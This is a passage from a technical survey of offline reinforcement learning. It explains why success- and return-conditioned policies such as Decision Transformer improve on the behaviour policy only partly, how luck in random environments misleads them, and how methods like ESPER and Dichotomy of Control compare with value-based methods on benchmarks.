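The size of the improvement depends heavily on how much of the outcome is due to chance. Suppose a corridor has two forks. At each fork, one turn leads onwards and the other ends the run in failure. The behaviour policy turns at random, so it succeeds a quarter of the time. Every successful run contains the correct turn at both forks, so after one round of training the success-conditioned policy always turns correctly and its success rate is 100%. The action-influence is 1 at each fork, so the estimated gain is $(1 + 1) \times 25 = 50$ percentage points. The actual gain is 75 points, and the other 25 come from the part of the change that $L$ leaves out.

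When the actions determine the outcomes, conditioning on success gives a policy that always succeeds. For a model that generates whole outputs, *RL's Razor* (2025) treats the distribution of successful samples as a projection of the original distribution, meaning that it is the closest to the original of all the distributions that always succeed.

Russo's own example goes the other way. It is a *bandit*, a problem with a single decision in which the agent pulls one of several levers, or arms. One arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and the behaviour policy pulls each half the time. Its success rate is 0.5. Among the successes, 49.5% came from the worse arm and 50.5% from the better one, so these are the new policy's probabilities, and its success rate is

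$$0.495 \times 0.495 + 0.505 \times 0.505 = 0.50005$$

Always pulling the better arm would give an expected return of 0.505, so one round of conditioning gets 1% of the possible gain, even with unlimited data. The action-influence is $(0.005/0.5)^2 = 0.0001$, which equals the relative improvement, $0.00005/0.5$.

Q-learning with this much data would find the better arm and always pull it. Conditioning on success instead selects each arm in proportion to its share of the successes, which here is nearly the same as its share of the pulls. The improvement depends on the ratio between the success rates. If the arms succeed with probabilities 0.005 and 0.015, the gap is still 0.01, but the better arm accounts for three quarters of the successes. Conditioning then raises the success rate from 0.01 to 0.0125, half of the possible gain.

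Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeating the process approaches the best policy that uses only the behaviour policy's actions. Another remedy is to strengthen the reweighting when the policy runs, by raising the reweighting factor to a power. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) describes this for diffusion models, which generate an action by gradually removing noise, and the resulting policy still improves on the original. In the two-armed bandit, a power of 100 would raise the better arm's probability to 88% and capture 76% of the possible gain, but it would also magnify any error in the network's estimate of the factor.

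### Rare actions

Conditioning is especially slow to make an action common if the behaviour policy seldom took it. Since $Q(s,a)$ can't exceed 1, conditioning can multiply an action's probability by at most $1/V(s)$. If the behaviour policy succeeds half the time, conditioning raises the probability of an action that always succeeds from, say, one in a thousand to only two in a thousand.

The $\chi^2$ limit reflects the same caution. Most trust-region methods instead limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two policies' probabilities. Russo compares how much each limit lets the probability of a rare action rise. If the behaviour policy takes the action with a small probability $\delta$, the highest allowed probability is proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$ under a fixed $\chi^2$ limit and to $1/\log(1/\delta)$ under a fixed limit on the KL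 divergence of the new policy from the old. If $\delta$ is one in a million, a limit of 1 on the $\chi^2$ divergence allows a probability of about 0.001, while the same limit on the KL divergence allows almost 0.1.

Dropping actions produces much less divergence by comparison. In one of Russo's examples, the behaviour policy takes two actions 49% of the time each and a third 2% of the time. Always taking one of the common actions gives a $\chi^2$ divergence of about 1, while always taking the rare one gives 49. TRPO has the opposite bias because it uses the KL divergence in the other direction, of the old policy from the new, which becomes infinite if the new policy drops any action that the old one took.

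This caution is useful because estimates for rare actions rest on the least data. The value-based methods described in the background section fail offline by moving towards actions they have overrated. By contrast, when a success-conditioned policy fails in Russo's setting, it stays close to the behaviour policy.

### Reading the improvement from the policy change

Because the three quantities in the identity are equal, an engineer can estimate the improvement without running the new policy. Russo's procedure takes a set of successful episodes that were not used in training, queries the old and the new policy at every state in them, and computes

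$$\sum_a \frac{\big(\pi_+(a \mid s) - \beta(a \mid s)\big)^2}{\beta(a \mid s)}$$

The program adds these numbers up within each episode and averages the totals to estimate $L(\pi_+)$ divided by the old success rate. This requires no new episodes or labels, which can be the expensive part of training a robot or a language model. The calculation has to use the full probability distribution at each state. Using only the action taken in the episode would bias the estimate, since successful episodes over-represent good actions.

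A result near zero means training has achieved almost nothing. A large result is harder to interpret, because the identity holds only for the exact conditional policy. A network that overfits a few successful episodes can also end up far from the behaviour policy without improving on it. Russo bounds how much an imperfect fit reduces success, but leaves open how well the diagnostic works in large training runs.

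### The link to policy gradients

When returns are 1 for success and 0 for failure, return-conditioned methods and policy gradients begin with the same step, though they are often presented as alternatives. With these returns, REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method from the background section, learns only from the successes. Success conditioning also trains only on the successes, using the log-likelihood loss.

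Let $\rho$ be the success rate of the current policy. If the data come from that policy, Russo shows that the direction that reduces the loss fastest is

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\,\nabla \rho$$

This is the REINFORCE direction with a different step size, so success conditioning with fresh episodes after every update is REINFORCE. The methods differ when many updates use the same episodes. Those episodes are out of date for REINFORCE as soon as the policy changes, but they stay valid for success conditioning because its target is still $\pi_+$ for the policy that produced them.

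The equivalence depends on putting all the successes in one pool. Language models are often trained on many questions at once, and some methods average the successes for each question separately. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that this changes the objective from the probability $p$ of a correct answer to something close to its logarithm. Since

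$$\nabla \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p$$

a question that the model gets right 1% of the time receives 50 times the weight of one that it gets right half the time. Under REINFORCE, both would have the same weight.

There is some disagreement about which objective is better. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for the logarithm, on the grounds that it is the standard objective of supervised learning and that ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term of its series expansion:

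$$\log p = -(1-p) - \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} - \frac{(1-p)^3}{3} - \dots$$

Its experiments favoured the logarithm on every model and task tested, but Davis and Recht see no reason in principle to prefer it. When a question has several correct answers, the logarithm loses its usual statistical justification, and a flexible enough model maximises either objective by always answering correctly. This is compatible with the experiments, because the weighting can affect how quickly a model learns even when the best possible model is the same.

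### Improvement over an average policy

The guarantee is relative to the behaviour policy, which may be a poor standard if it is a mixture. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about agents that pursue several goals and learn from all their episodes together.

Suppose an agent has two goals, A and B, and receives each equally often. Going left reaches A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and going right does the reverse. The agent already goes left 90% of the time when its goal is A, and right 90% of the time when its goal is B, so it reaches A in 58% of its attempts at A. In the data pooled over both goals, it goes left half the time. Conditioning this pooled data on reaching A gives a policy that goes left 60% of the time, which reaches A in only 52% of attempts. The new policy beats the pooled average of 50%, as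 the theorem guarantees, but it is worse than the original policy.

Eysenbach and colleagues describe this as an averaging step followed by an improvement step. To undo the averaging, they train a second network to clone the pooled behaviour, and multiply the agent's earlier policy for a goal by the ratio of the two networks' outputs:

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s, \text{goal}) \;\propto\; \beta(a \mid s, \text{goal})\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s, \text{goal})}{\beta(a \mid s)}$$

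In the example, the correction raises the chance of going left for goal A to 93% and the success rate to 58.6%. On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, the median improvement was only 3%. It was 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues biased the agent's actions, and 62% when they made some goals much more common than others. The averaging step therefore does much more harm in some settings than in others, and it does the most when the goals call for different actions in the same states.

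### Return thresholds and filtered behaviour cloning

Most reinforcement learning tasks produce a range of returns, so we have to define success. Russo describes one way to do this that preserves the original objective, which is to scale the returns to lie between 0 and 1 and label each episode a success with probability equal to its scaled return. The success rate then equals the average scaled return, so all the guarantees carry over to the average return.

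The scaling of returns affects how much the policy changes. If every return lies between 900 and 1,000, dividing by 1,000 makes all the actions look almost equally successful, so the policy barely changes. Subtracting 900 first fixes this but requires a known lower bound. Štrupl and colleagues accept that limitation because nonlinear rescaling, such as taking an exponential, can change which policy is best.

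A common alternative is to count an episode as a success if its return exceeds a threshold. This is what filtered behaviour cloning does when it keeps only the best episodes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that a perfect fit to the episodes with a return of at least $\theta$ gives

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{return} \ge \theta \mid s,a)}{P(\text{return} \ge \theta \mid s)}$$

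which is the return-conditioned formula with "at least $\theta$" in place of "exactly $g$". The filtered clone is a weighted average of the return-conditioned policies for all the returns above the threshold, with the commonest returns weighted most. If the threshold is the highest return in the data, the two methods compute the same policy.

Filtering discards data and yields only one policy, whereas a return-conditioned network has to represent a policy for every return. With infinite data and a perfect fit, these differences don't affect how good a policy either method can reach at a high return.

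A threshold usually isn't faithful to the average return, and Russo gives an exact formula for what it gains and loses. Compared with the faithful labels, the improvement in average return at a state, before counting any changes at later states, is multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{I_\theta(s)}{I(s)}} \times \text{correlation}$$

Here $I_\theta$ is the action-influence when success means passing the threshold. The correlation is between the actions' advantages under the two definitions of success. A high threshold can separate good actions from ordinary ones more sharply, which raises the first factor. It can also favour actions whose returns are merely more variable, which lowers the correlation and can make it negative.

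Russo's illustration is a bandit with 100 arms. One special arm pays about 0.9 on average, and its payoffs are usually close to that. The other 99 pay 0.5 on average, but their payoffs tend to fall near 0 or 1. The behaviour policy pulls every arm equally often. As the threshold rises, the improvement at first grows well beyond what the faithful labels give, because the special arm nearly always passes and the others mostly fail. At very high thresholds, the other arms pass more often than the special one, and the new policy is worse than the behaviour policy.

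In Russo's version the 99 arms vary somewhat in how erratic they are. Giving them all the middle value of his range makes the effect easy to calculate:

| What counts as success | Probability of the special arm | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy, no conditioning | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful labels | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Payoff above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Payoff above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |
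| Payoff of exactly 0.9 | 5.2% | 0.521 |
| Payoff of exactly 0.99 | 0.9% | 0.5036 |

The last two rows show what a return-conditioned policy would compute. Requesting 0.9, the special arm's typical payoff, works better than either threshold, while requesting 0.99 does slightly worse than not conditioning at all. An operator who asks for the highest return on record can therefore get a worse policy than one who asks for less. Even the best row captures only about 4% of the gain available from always pulling the special arm, because that arm supplies 1% of the data and conditioning raises its share to only about 5%.

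## Random environments: when a high return was luck

Training treats every recorded episode as a correct demonstration of how to earn its return. This is true in a deterministic environment, where repeating the actions repeats the result. In a random environment, the return also depends on events that no policy controls, and the high-return episodes are those in which these events went unusually well. A policy trained on them can imitate the actions but, in Russo's words, "cannot re-create the luck".

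*Skill or Luck?* (2024) makes the distinction exact. Leaving out discounting, the return $G$ of an episode is

$$G = V(s_1) + \sum_t A(s_t, a_t) + \sum_t B(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $V(s_1)$ is the policy's average return from the start. The advantages $A$ measure how much the agent's choices helped, which is skill. Each $B$ measures how much better a step turned out than the same action does on average, which is luck. A return-conditioned policy receives only the sum of these terms.

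### Two bandits

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show the damage with one-step problems. In the first, which we can call the long-shot bandit, action 1 always pays $1-\epsilon$. Action 2 pays 1 with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise nothing. The behaviour policy picks each half the time. If the operator requests a return of 1, the reweighting formula from the previous section gives

$$\pi(\text{action 1} \mid g = 1) = 0.5 \times \frac{0}{0.5\,\epsilon} = 0$$

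The policy always picks the bad action, because only that action has ever returned exactly 1. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, its average return is 0.1, whereas the safe action would return 0.9. A winning long shot's return of 1 decomposes into an average of 0.5, a skill of −0.4 and a luck of +0.9. The safe action has a skill of +0.4 and no luck, so its return is lower, at 0.9.

Requesting a return of 0.9 would fix this, because only the safe action ever pays 0.9 and the policy would always choose it. No choice of requested return fixes the neglected-arm bandit. There, the good action pays 1 with probability $1-\epsilon$, but the behaviour policy picks it only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. The rest of the time it picks the bad action, which pays 1 with probability $\epsilon$.

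With $\epsilon = 0.1$, 100 records contain 10 pulls of the good action, of which 9 paid, and 90 pulls of the bad one, of which 9 also paid. Conditioned on a return of 1, the policy therefore selects each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average. Conditioned on 0, the only other return in the data, it selects the good action about 1% of the time. No target return earns more than 0.5 on average, and collecting more data doesn't change this.

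Conditioning fails differently in the two bandits. In the neglected-arm bandit, it raises the average return from 0.18 to 0.5, still far short of 0.9. A second round of training on fresh episodes would raise the good action's share to 90%. In the long-shot bandit, conditioning lowers the average return from 0.5 to 0.1, and further rounds would leave it there because the requested return is a poor proxy for the average return.

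A request for exactly what the safe action pays can fail too. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a gambling task with three actions that the behaviour policy picks equally often. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. A third of the episodes that earned 1 came from this gamble, so a policy asked for 1 gambles a third of the time and averages

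$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

The failed gambles are missing from the episodes that the policy imitates. In that subset, gambling always works.

### How close to deterministic is close enough

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' Theorem 1 bounds the loss. It concerns episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, unlimited data and a perfect fit, and it makes three assumptions:

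1. *Return coverage.* From every starting state, the behaviour policy earns the requested return with probability at least $\alpha$.
2. *Near-determinism.* Every action in every state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and the probability of anything else is at most $\epsilon$.
3. *A consistent target.* The request falls by exactly the reward received at each step, as it does in the standard run-time loop.

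Write $f(s_1)$ for the return requested at the start and $J(\pi_f)$ for the average return that the policy earns. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

One factor of $H$ appears because a surprise can happen at any step, so the probability of at least one in an episode is at most $\epsilon H$. The other appears because a surprise can reduce the return by as much as $H$. The $1/\alpha$ appears because the policy imitates only the episodes that earned the requested return. If up to $\epsilon H$ of all episodes contained a surprise, and only a fraction $\alpha$ earned that return, then up to $\epsilon H/\alpha$ of the imitated episodes may have earned it only because of a surprise. The 2 covers surprises that happen while the policy runs.

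For an episode of 1,000 steps and a return that one episode in ten achieves, the bound is $12{,}000{,}000\,\epsilon$. The return can't exceed 1,000, so the bound is informative only if surprises are rarer than about one in 12,000 steps. This is a worst case, and the policy will do better than the bound suggests in many noisy tasks. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that the bound is tight up to constant factors in some problems, including the long-shot bandit. There the coverage of a return of 1 is $\epsilon/2$, so $\epsilon/\alpha$ equals 2 however small $\epsilon$ is. Even in a nearly deterministic environment, then, a policy can do badly when asked for a return that only a surprise can produce.

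If $\epsilon$ is zero, the bound is zero for any $H$ and any $\alpha$ above zero, which gives the optimality result for deterministic environments from the previous section. The starting state can still be random, as long as the operator requests the best return achievable from each starting state. This matters in robotics, where the starting positions of objects usually vary.

Štrupl and Szehr (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, prove that versions of these methods that retrain on their own episodes are near-optimal when the transition probabilities are close enough to deterministic, and that their performance degrades continuously as randomness appears.

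### ESPER: conditioning on an average

Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way can reliably reach a goal if and only if knowing that an episode reached the goal gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. Earning 1 in the gambling task doesn't meet this condition, because it reveals that any gamble the agent took paid off. The goal of taking the safe action does meet it.

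Their method, ESPER, sorts the episodes into clusters that pass the test and conditions on each cluster's average return. It has three phases:

1. A network reads each episode and assigns it a cluster label $c$. A rival network tries to predict the next state from the history and the label.
2. Another network learns the average return of the episodes with each label.
3. An ordinary return-conditioned policy trains on these averages in place of the recorded returns.

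The first phase does the difficult work. The labelling network minimises

$$-\lambda_1 \log p(a_t \mid s_t, c) \;+\; \lambda_2 \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t, a_t, c)$$

The second term removes luck from the labels by penalising those that help the rival to predict the next state. Giving everything the same label would minimise this penalty, so the first term rewards labels that help to predict the agent's actions. In the gambling task, the ideal labels are the three actions, and requesting an average return of 1 then selects the safe action.

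Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three tasks where the best possible average is 1. One was the gambling task, with 100,000 recorded steps. Another was Connect Four against an opponent that leaves the rightmost column alone 20% of the time, so that a player who just stacks pieces there sometimes wins. The third was a version of 2048 in which making a 128 tile earns 1. They tuned the target return for each method that uses one and ran three seeds:

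| | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

As the theory predicts, Decision Transformer did no better on 2048 when its data increased from 250,000 to 5 million steps. ESPER's returns also followed the requested returns much more closely than Decision Transformer's did, which is useful to an operator who can't try several targets.

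The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The paper's own discussion of Connect Four puts the return-conditioned agent's ceiling at 0.2, not 0.8. Wang and colleagues later scored 0.93 with an ordinary Decision Transformer on a version of 2048, which suggests that the data or the tuning matters a lot.

ESPER also needs a reasonably good model of the environment's dynamics, and the adversarial training is sensitive to its settings. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) object in *Dichotomy of Control* that the rival network predicts states but not rewards, so the labels can reflect luck in the rewards. They also point out that two clusters can have the same average return but very different behaviour, and a policy conditioned on that average would mix the two behaviours.

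### Dichotomy of Control

Yang and colleagues drop the return as an input altogether. Their policy conditions on a learned code $z$, a vector of numbers that summarises what happened later in the episode (the next 20 steps, in their experiments). Training makes $z$ as useful as possible for predicting the agent's actions, subject to two constraints at every step:

$$\text{MI}(r_t;\, z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \text{MI}(s_{t+1};\, z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0$$

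MI is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another, and $h_t$ is the history up to and including the current state. Under these constraints, the code can carry information about what the agent will do but not about how the environment will respond. In practice, a penalty enforces the constraints only approximately.

A code has no natural scale, so the operator can't request a high one. Instead, a second network learns the average return that goes with each code, and a third learns which codes are plausible from the starting state. At run time the program samples many plausible codes, picks the one with the highest predicted return and keeps it for the whole episode.

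The guarantee is *consistency*, meaning that the predicted average return for a code equals the average return the policy earns with it. If $z$ carries no information about the environment's responses, then the episodes with a given code contain good and bad luck in the true proportions. Running the policy with that code therefore reproduces the same distribution of episodes and the same average return. This assumes a perfect fit and data that match the environment in which the policy will run. Consistency is weaker than optimality, since the method can only choose among behaviours that the codes describe, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't stitch.

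They ran the neglected-arm bandit with 1,000 samples and $\epsilon$ between 0.1 and 0.5. Return conditioning and filtered behaviour cloning chose the arms equally often at every setting, while Dichotomy of Control performed close to the best possible.

The Dichotomy of Control paper tested both methods on FrozenLake, a grid where the agent sometimes slips sideways, using 100 training episodes and varying the share of random actions in the data. With 30% random actions, Decision Transformer did as well as Dichotomy of Control. With 70%, Decision Transformer was barely better than behaviour cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well. Luck harmed Decision Transformer most when the data contained little good behaviour, as in the neglected-arm bandit.

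Dichotomy of Control also generally beat Decision Transformer on simulated bodies with noise added to their movements, with a larger margin on harder ones such as a humanoid. A simpler method that limits the total information in the code without separating actions from luck did too, but it was sensitive to how tight the limit was.

### Unbiased success labels

Russo's faithful labels from the previous section need no extra networks. They mark an episode a success with probability equal to its scaled return. A lucky episode can still count as a success, but an action's share of the successes depends on its average return, so a rare high return affects that share only through the average. Weighting each episode by its scaled return gives the same policy without the random draw.

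Russo's analysis is purely theoretical, but the two bandits are easy to work through. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the average returns are:

| | Long-shot bandit | Neglected-arm bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Request a return of 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Best possible request | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Unbiased success labels | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Request the best action's average return | 0.90 | 0.90 |

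The last row shows what ESPER and Dichotomy of Control would achieve if their training worked perfectly. The labels almost completely fix the long-shot bandit but don't help with the neglected arm, where the returns are already 0 or 1. They guarantee that each round moves the policy in the right direction, but the step may be small.

### Opponents and other moving targets

ESPER averages over what the environment did in the data, which is a mistake if the environment includes an opponent who will play differently later. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (2024) tested ESPER and Decision Transformer in small games against an opponent who plays optimally, and found both vulnerable. The paper's own method conditions on the worst-case return, but luck affects that return again if the game also involves chance.

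*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) gives an example in which two of the player's three moves guarantee 8 points. After the third, the opponent's best reply leads to a position worth 5 points with probability 90% and to one worth 15 with probability 10%, an average of 6. The worst-case method favours the third move because it can lead to 15 points. Tang and colleagues instead condition on the average return over chance, given the opponent's best reply. Their method got the highest worst-case returns across five small synthetic games, though random play had covered every possible episode in them.

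### Noisy data in practice

Adding noise only during evaluation tests how well a policy recovers from disturbances, not whether lucky records in the training data distorted what it learned. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) trained agents on data collected without such noise, then added noise to their actions during evaluation. With moderate noise and good data, Decision Transformer and CQL lost about the same share of their scores. With heavier noise and poorer data, CQL held up better.

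Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis (2026), in *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control*, trained on data that really were random. Their simulated mobile network has three base stations and five users who wander about. The agent adjusts how strong a user's signal must be for each station to connect, and the reward depends on the users' data rates. The full dataset has 500 expert and 500 medium episodes of 100 steps each. Scores run from 0 for random play to 100 for the expert:

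| Setting | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Users move little | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Users move a lot | 81.5 | 84.8 |
| – with half the medium episodes removed | 81.7 | 82.3 |
| – with half of both kinds removed | 73.2 | 81.0 |
| – with half the expert episodes removed | 59.9 | 81.4 |
| Users move a lot and signals fade at random | 47.7 | 94.0 |

Removing expert episodes hurt Decision Transformer more than removing the same share of both expert and medium episodes. With fewer expert episodes, lucky medium episodes make up more of the high returns, as in the neglected-arm problem. Fading hurt most because it scrambles the rewards without changing the recorded states, so the return becomes a poor measure of which actions were good.

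Each score averages only 30 test episodes, with a standard deviation of around 50 to 65 points in the noisy settings. The 3-point difference under heavy movement is therefore well within the noise, while the 46-point difference under fading is probably real. Helson and colleagues also tested the LunarLander game with wind, which lowered Decision Transformer's score by about 7 points and CQL's by about 4.

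CQL handles randomness because it estimates an average over what can happen next. Methods that learn value estimates in other ways can still overestimate actions that succeeded by luck. In the teleport mazes of *OGBench* (2024), a suite of goal-reaching tasks, a portal sends the agent to one of several exits at random. On one such dataset, plain goal-conditioned behaviour cloning reached the goal in 31% of attempts, and the success rates of five other, more elaborate methods ranged from 4% to 44%.

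*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem a *path mirage*. Many offline goal-conditioned methods train a state's value on the observed next state and penalise underestimates more than overestimates. This favours good actions but also lucky outcomes, so a portal that occasionally leads near the goal looks like a shortcut. The paper's method identifies states from which the recorded futures diverge and avoids routes that might end where the goal can't be reached.

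### Which tasks are nearly deterministic

The problem is easy to miss on the standard benchmarks because they involve little chance. Simulated locomotion is deterministic by default, and Paster and colleagues describe Atari games as near-deterministic. They list driving, conversation and finding one's way through an unknown place as tasks that are random, either inherently or because the agent sees only part of the situation. Hidden information has the same effect as chance, since two situations that look identical to the agent can end differently. In *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2023) observe that uncertainty in driving accumulates over time. They condition on returns cut off early, which gives other road users less time to affect the label.

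Text generation is a clear example of a deterministic task, because the state is the text so far and choosing a token appends it. A language model may sample a correct answer by chance, but the chance is in its own choices, and training can make those choices more likely. Russo shows that in this setting the states in successful records match those the trained policy will visit, so a policy that fits the records well incurs no further penalty when it is used. This requires a reliable grader, because if the grader sometimes accepts wrong answers, some of the successes are luck.

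By contrast, *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) notes that when a language model operates software, returns vary widely even if the rewards are deterministic, because tasks are long and the agent sees only part of the system. The paper's method repeatedly draws a small batch of past episodes and trains on the best few. The paper proves that this kind of selection favours risky behaviour, though only up to a limit that depends on how strict the selection is. On two language-model tasks, the puzzle game Sokoban and question answering with a search engine, the method matched standard methods that correct for noise with a value model or repeated attempts from the same starting point.

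## High returns that are rare or absent in the data

In a deterministic environment, a high return can't be due to luck, and with unlimited data a return-conditioned policy can earn any return that the behaviour policy sometimes earned. But real datasets are finite, and a return high enough to be worth requesting may be too rare to appear in a dataset of practical size, or the behaviour policy may never earn it.

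Both problems come from learning from whole episodes. An action gets a high label only if the recorded agent also played well afterwards. Dynamic programming learns from single transitions (state, action, reward and next state) and can combine them from different episodes.

### A good episode that occurs once in ten billion

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a four-state example to show how high returns can be rare in the data. The only randomness comes from the behaviour policy. From the first state, it enters a good room or a mediocre room with equal probability. In the good room, one action gives 1 point and keeps the agent there, but the behaviour policy takes it only one time in ten. In the mediocre room, one action gives half a point and keeps the agent there, and the behaviour policy takes it half the time. The other action in each room leads to a dead end with no reward. The best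 plan is to enter the good room and collect a point at every remaining step.

Suppose the operator requests $k$ points. Earning them in the good room takes $k$ rewarded actions in a row, which has probability $0.1^k$. In the mediocre room it takes $2k$ rewarded actions in a row, which has probability $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$. Among episodes that earned $k$ points, those from the mediocre room therefore outnumber those from the good room by a factor that grows roughly as $2.5^k$. At $k = 5$ the factor is close to 100, so a policy asked for 5 points enters the mediocre room almost every time.

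If an episode lasts $H$ steps, the mediocre room can't pay more than $H/2$ points, so a request above $H/2$ does point to the good room. But the behaviour policy earns that much in fewer than one in $10^{H/2}$ episodes. For a 20-step episode, that is one in ten billion. (A request for 0 also favours the good room, but only because the behaviour policy usually leaves it at once, and the conditioned policy would do the same.)

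A hundred episodes are plenty for dynamic programming. The agent enters the good room in about fifty of them and takes the rewarded action in about five of those, which is enough to show that the action gives 1 point and leads back to the same room. Repeating the action is therefore the best plan, even if no recorded agent took it more than twice.

Filtered behaviour cloning has the same weakness, since it would have to keep only an exponentially small share of the episodes. A return-conditioned network also trains on the rest and may learn something from them about earning high returns, but in this example it mostly learns from them to enter the wrong room.

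### A good episode that never occurs

In another example from the same paper, the data come from two sources. Some episodes begin at a start state, where the agent picks one of two turns at random. One turn leads to a junction, where the agent in these episodes always takes the wrong exit and earns 0. Other episodes begin elsewhere, pass through the same junction and take the correct exit for 1 point. The data contain every step of a route from the start state to the reward, but no single episode follows the whole route.

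If the operator requests a return of 1 at the start, the conditioned policy is undefined, because no episode that began there earned 1. If the operator requests 0, the policy reaches the junction half the time, but the request is still 0, so it takes the wrong exit. If the operator switched the request to 1 at the junction, a policy that sees only the current state would take the right exit and earn 0.5 on average. Switching wouldn't help Decision Transformer, because its input includes the earlier steps, and no episode that began at the start earned 1.

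Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, prove that this kind of failure can occur even when the data contain every action in every state. A small example shows how. Two doors, A and B, lead into the same room, where action C pays 1 point and action D pays nothing. One of the doors also pays 1 point. Compare two worlds:

| | Door that pays | Recorded episodes | Best plan |
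|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | B | A then C; B then D | B then C, for 2 points |
| World 2 | A | A then D; B then C | A then C, for 2 points |

All four recorded episodes earn 1 point. Splitting them into training examples gives the same four examples in both worlds: door A with a return of 1, door B with a return of 1, action C with a return of 1, and action D with a return of 0. A method that learns only from these examples must choose between the doors the same way in both worlds, so in at least one world it misses the better door half the time or more. Q-learning uses the individual rewards and finds the best plan in both worlds.

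A Decision Transformer receives the rewards indirectly, through the differences between successive returns-to-go. But both episodes begin with the same requested return and different doors, so nothing in its training favours one door when the operator requests a return of 2. Zhou and colleagues prove that it fails with some probability in such cases, assuming that a network given a request absent from its training data imitates a mixture of the recorded episodes.

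### Experiments with a moving point

In practice, a network might extrapolate well to returns it has never seen. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that moves around a plane with a goal region in the middle. The behaviour policy was a random walk that drifted towards the top right, and each dataset had 100 episodes of 400 steps. They kept the walk the same and changed only the reward:

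- *Dense*: 1 inside the goal region, shrinking gradually with distance outside it.
- *Sparse*: 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.
- *Ring of fire*: 1 inside the goal region, −1 in a ring around it and 0 elsewhere.

The ring has a larger area than the goal, so a random walk that reaches the goal usually loses more points on the way in and out than it collects there. Hardly any episodes end with a positive return, although many contain the steps needed to get one.

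They compared Decision Transformer and the two-layer network of Emmons and colleagues with two value-based methods. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids estimating the value of actions that are not in the data, and TD3+BC penalises departures from the recorded actions. The return-conditioned methods did well with the dense reward, though not as well as IQL. They struggled with the sparse reward and never achieved a positive return with the ring of fire. Since the walk was the same throughout, the difference comes from how much information the returns carry about where the goal is. TD3+BC was sometimes unstable because the walk left parts of the plane unvisited.

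A test of stitching added a wall to the same environment and used two datasets. In the easier one, some episodes ran upwards from the starting area without reaching the goal, and others ran to the goal from the left. The two-layer network did almost as well as the value-based methods, while Decision Transformer failed completely because it kept following the recorded route to the top. The harder dataset added episodes that ran from the starting area to the right. On that dataset the two-layer network also failed, doing no better than filtered behaviour cloning.

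They argue that the earlier success did not depend on the requested return. The network had never seen that return in training, so it fell back on the most common behaviour, which happened to lead to a place the goal-reaching episodes passed through. When the most common behaviour led elsewhere, the network still followed it.

### AntMaze and the pen task

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that IQL and TD3+BC beat both the return-conditioned methods and behaviour cloning on most of the D4RL datasets they tested. The gap was largest on AntMaze, where the behaviour policy is very erratic, and the return-conditioned methods failed badly on the larger mazes.

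The result reversed on a task in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen. The human dataset has only 25 episodes, but the episodes are good and the reward is dense. TD3+BC was highly unstable, IQL roughly matched the two-layer network, and Decision Transformer beat all three, perhaps because it could use the history. With 5,000 expert episodes instead, the value-based methods recovered. Return conditioning thus had an advantage when good returns were common and the data covered few states.

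As described earlier, the two-layer network did about twice as well on AntMaze when conditioned on a place to reach instead of a return. Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?*, argue that a well-chosen input of this kind in effect enables stitching, because navigation divides naturally into a series of intermediate places. The operator has to know this structure in advance, whereas dynamic programming finds it from the rewards.

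Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, offer a simpler explanation. They found that most of the start and goal pairs tested in the D4RL mazes already occur together in the training data, so a policy conditioned on goals can score well without stitching. This also weakens AntMaze as evidence about stitching in general, because a method may fail on it by not learning from sparse rewards, and not only by failing to join episodes.

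### Return coverage against Bellman completeness

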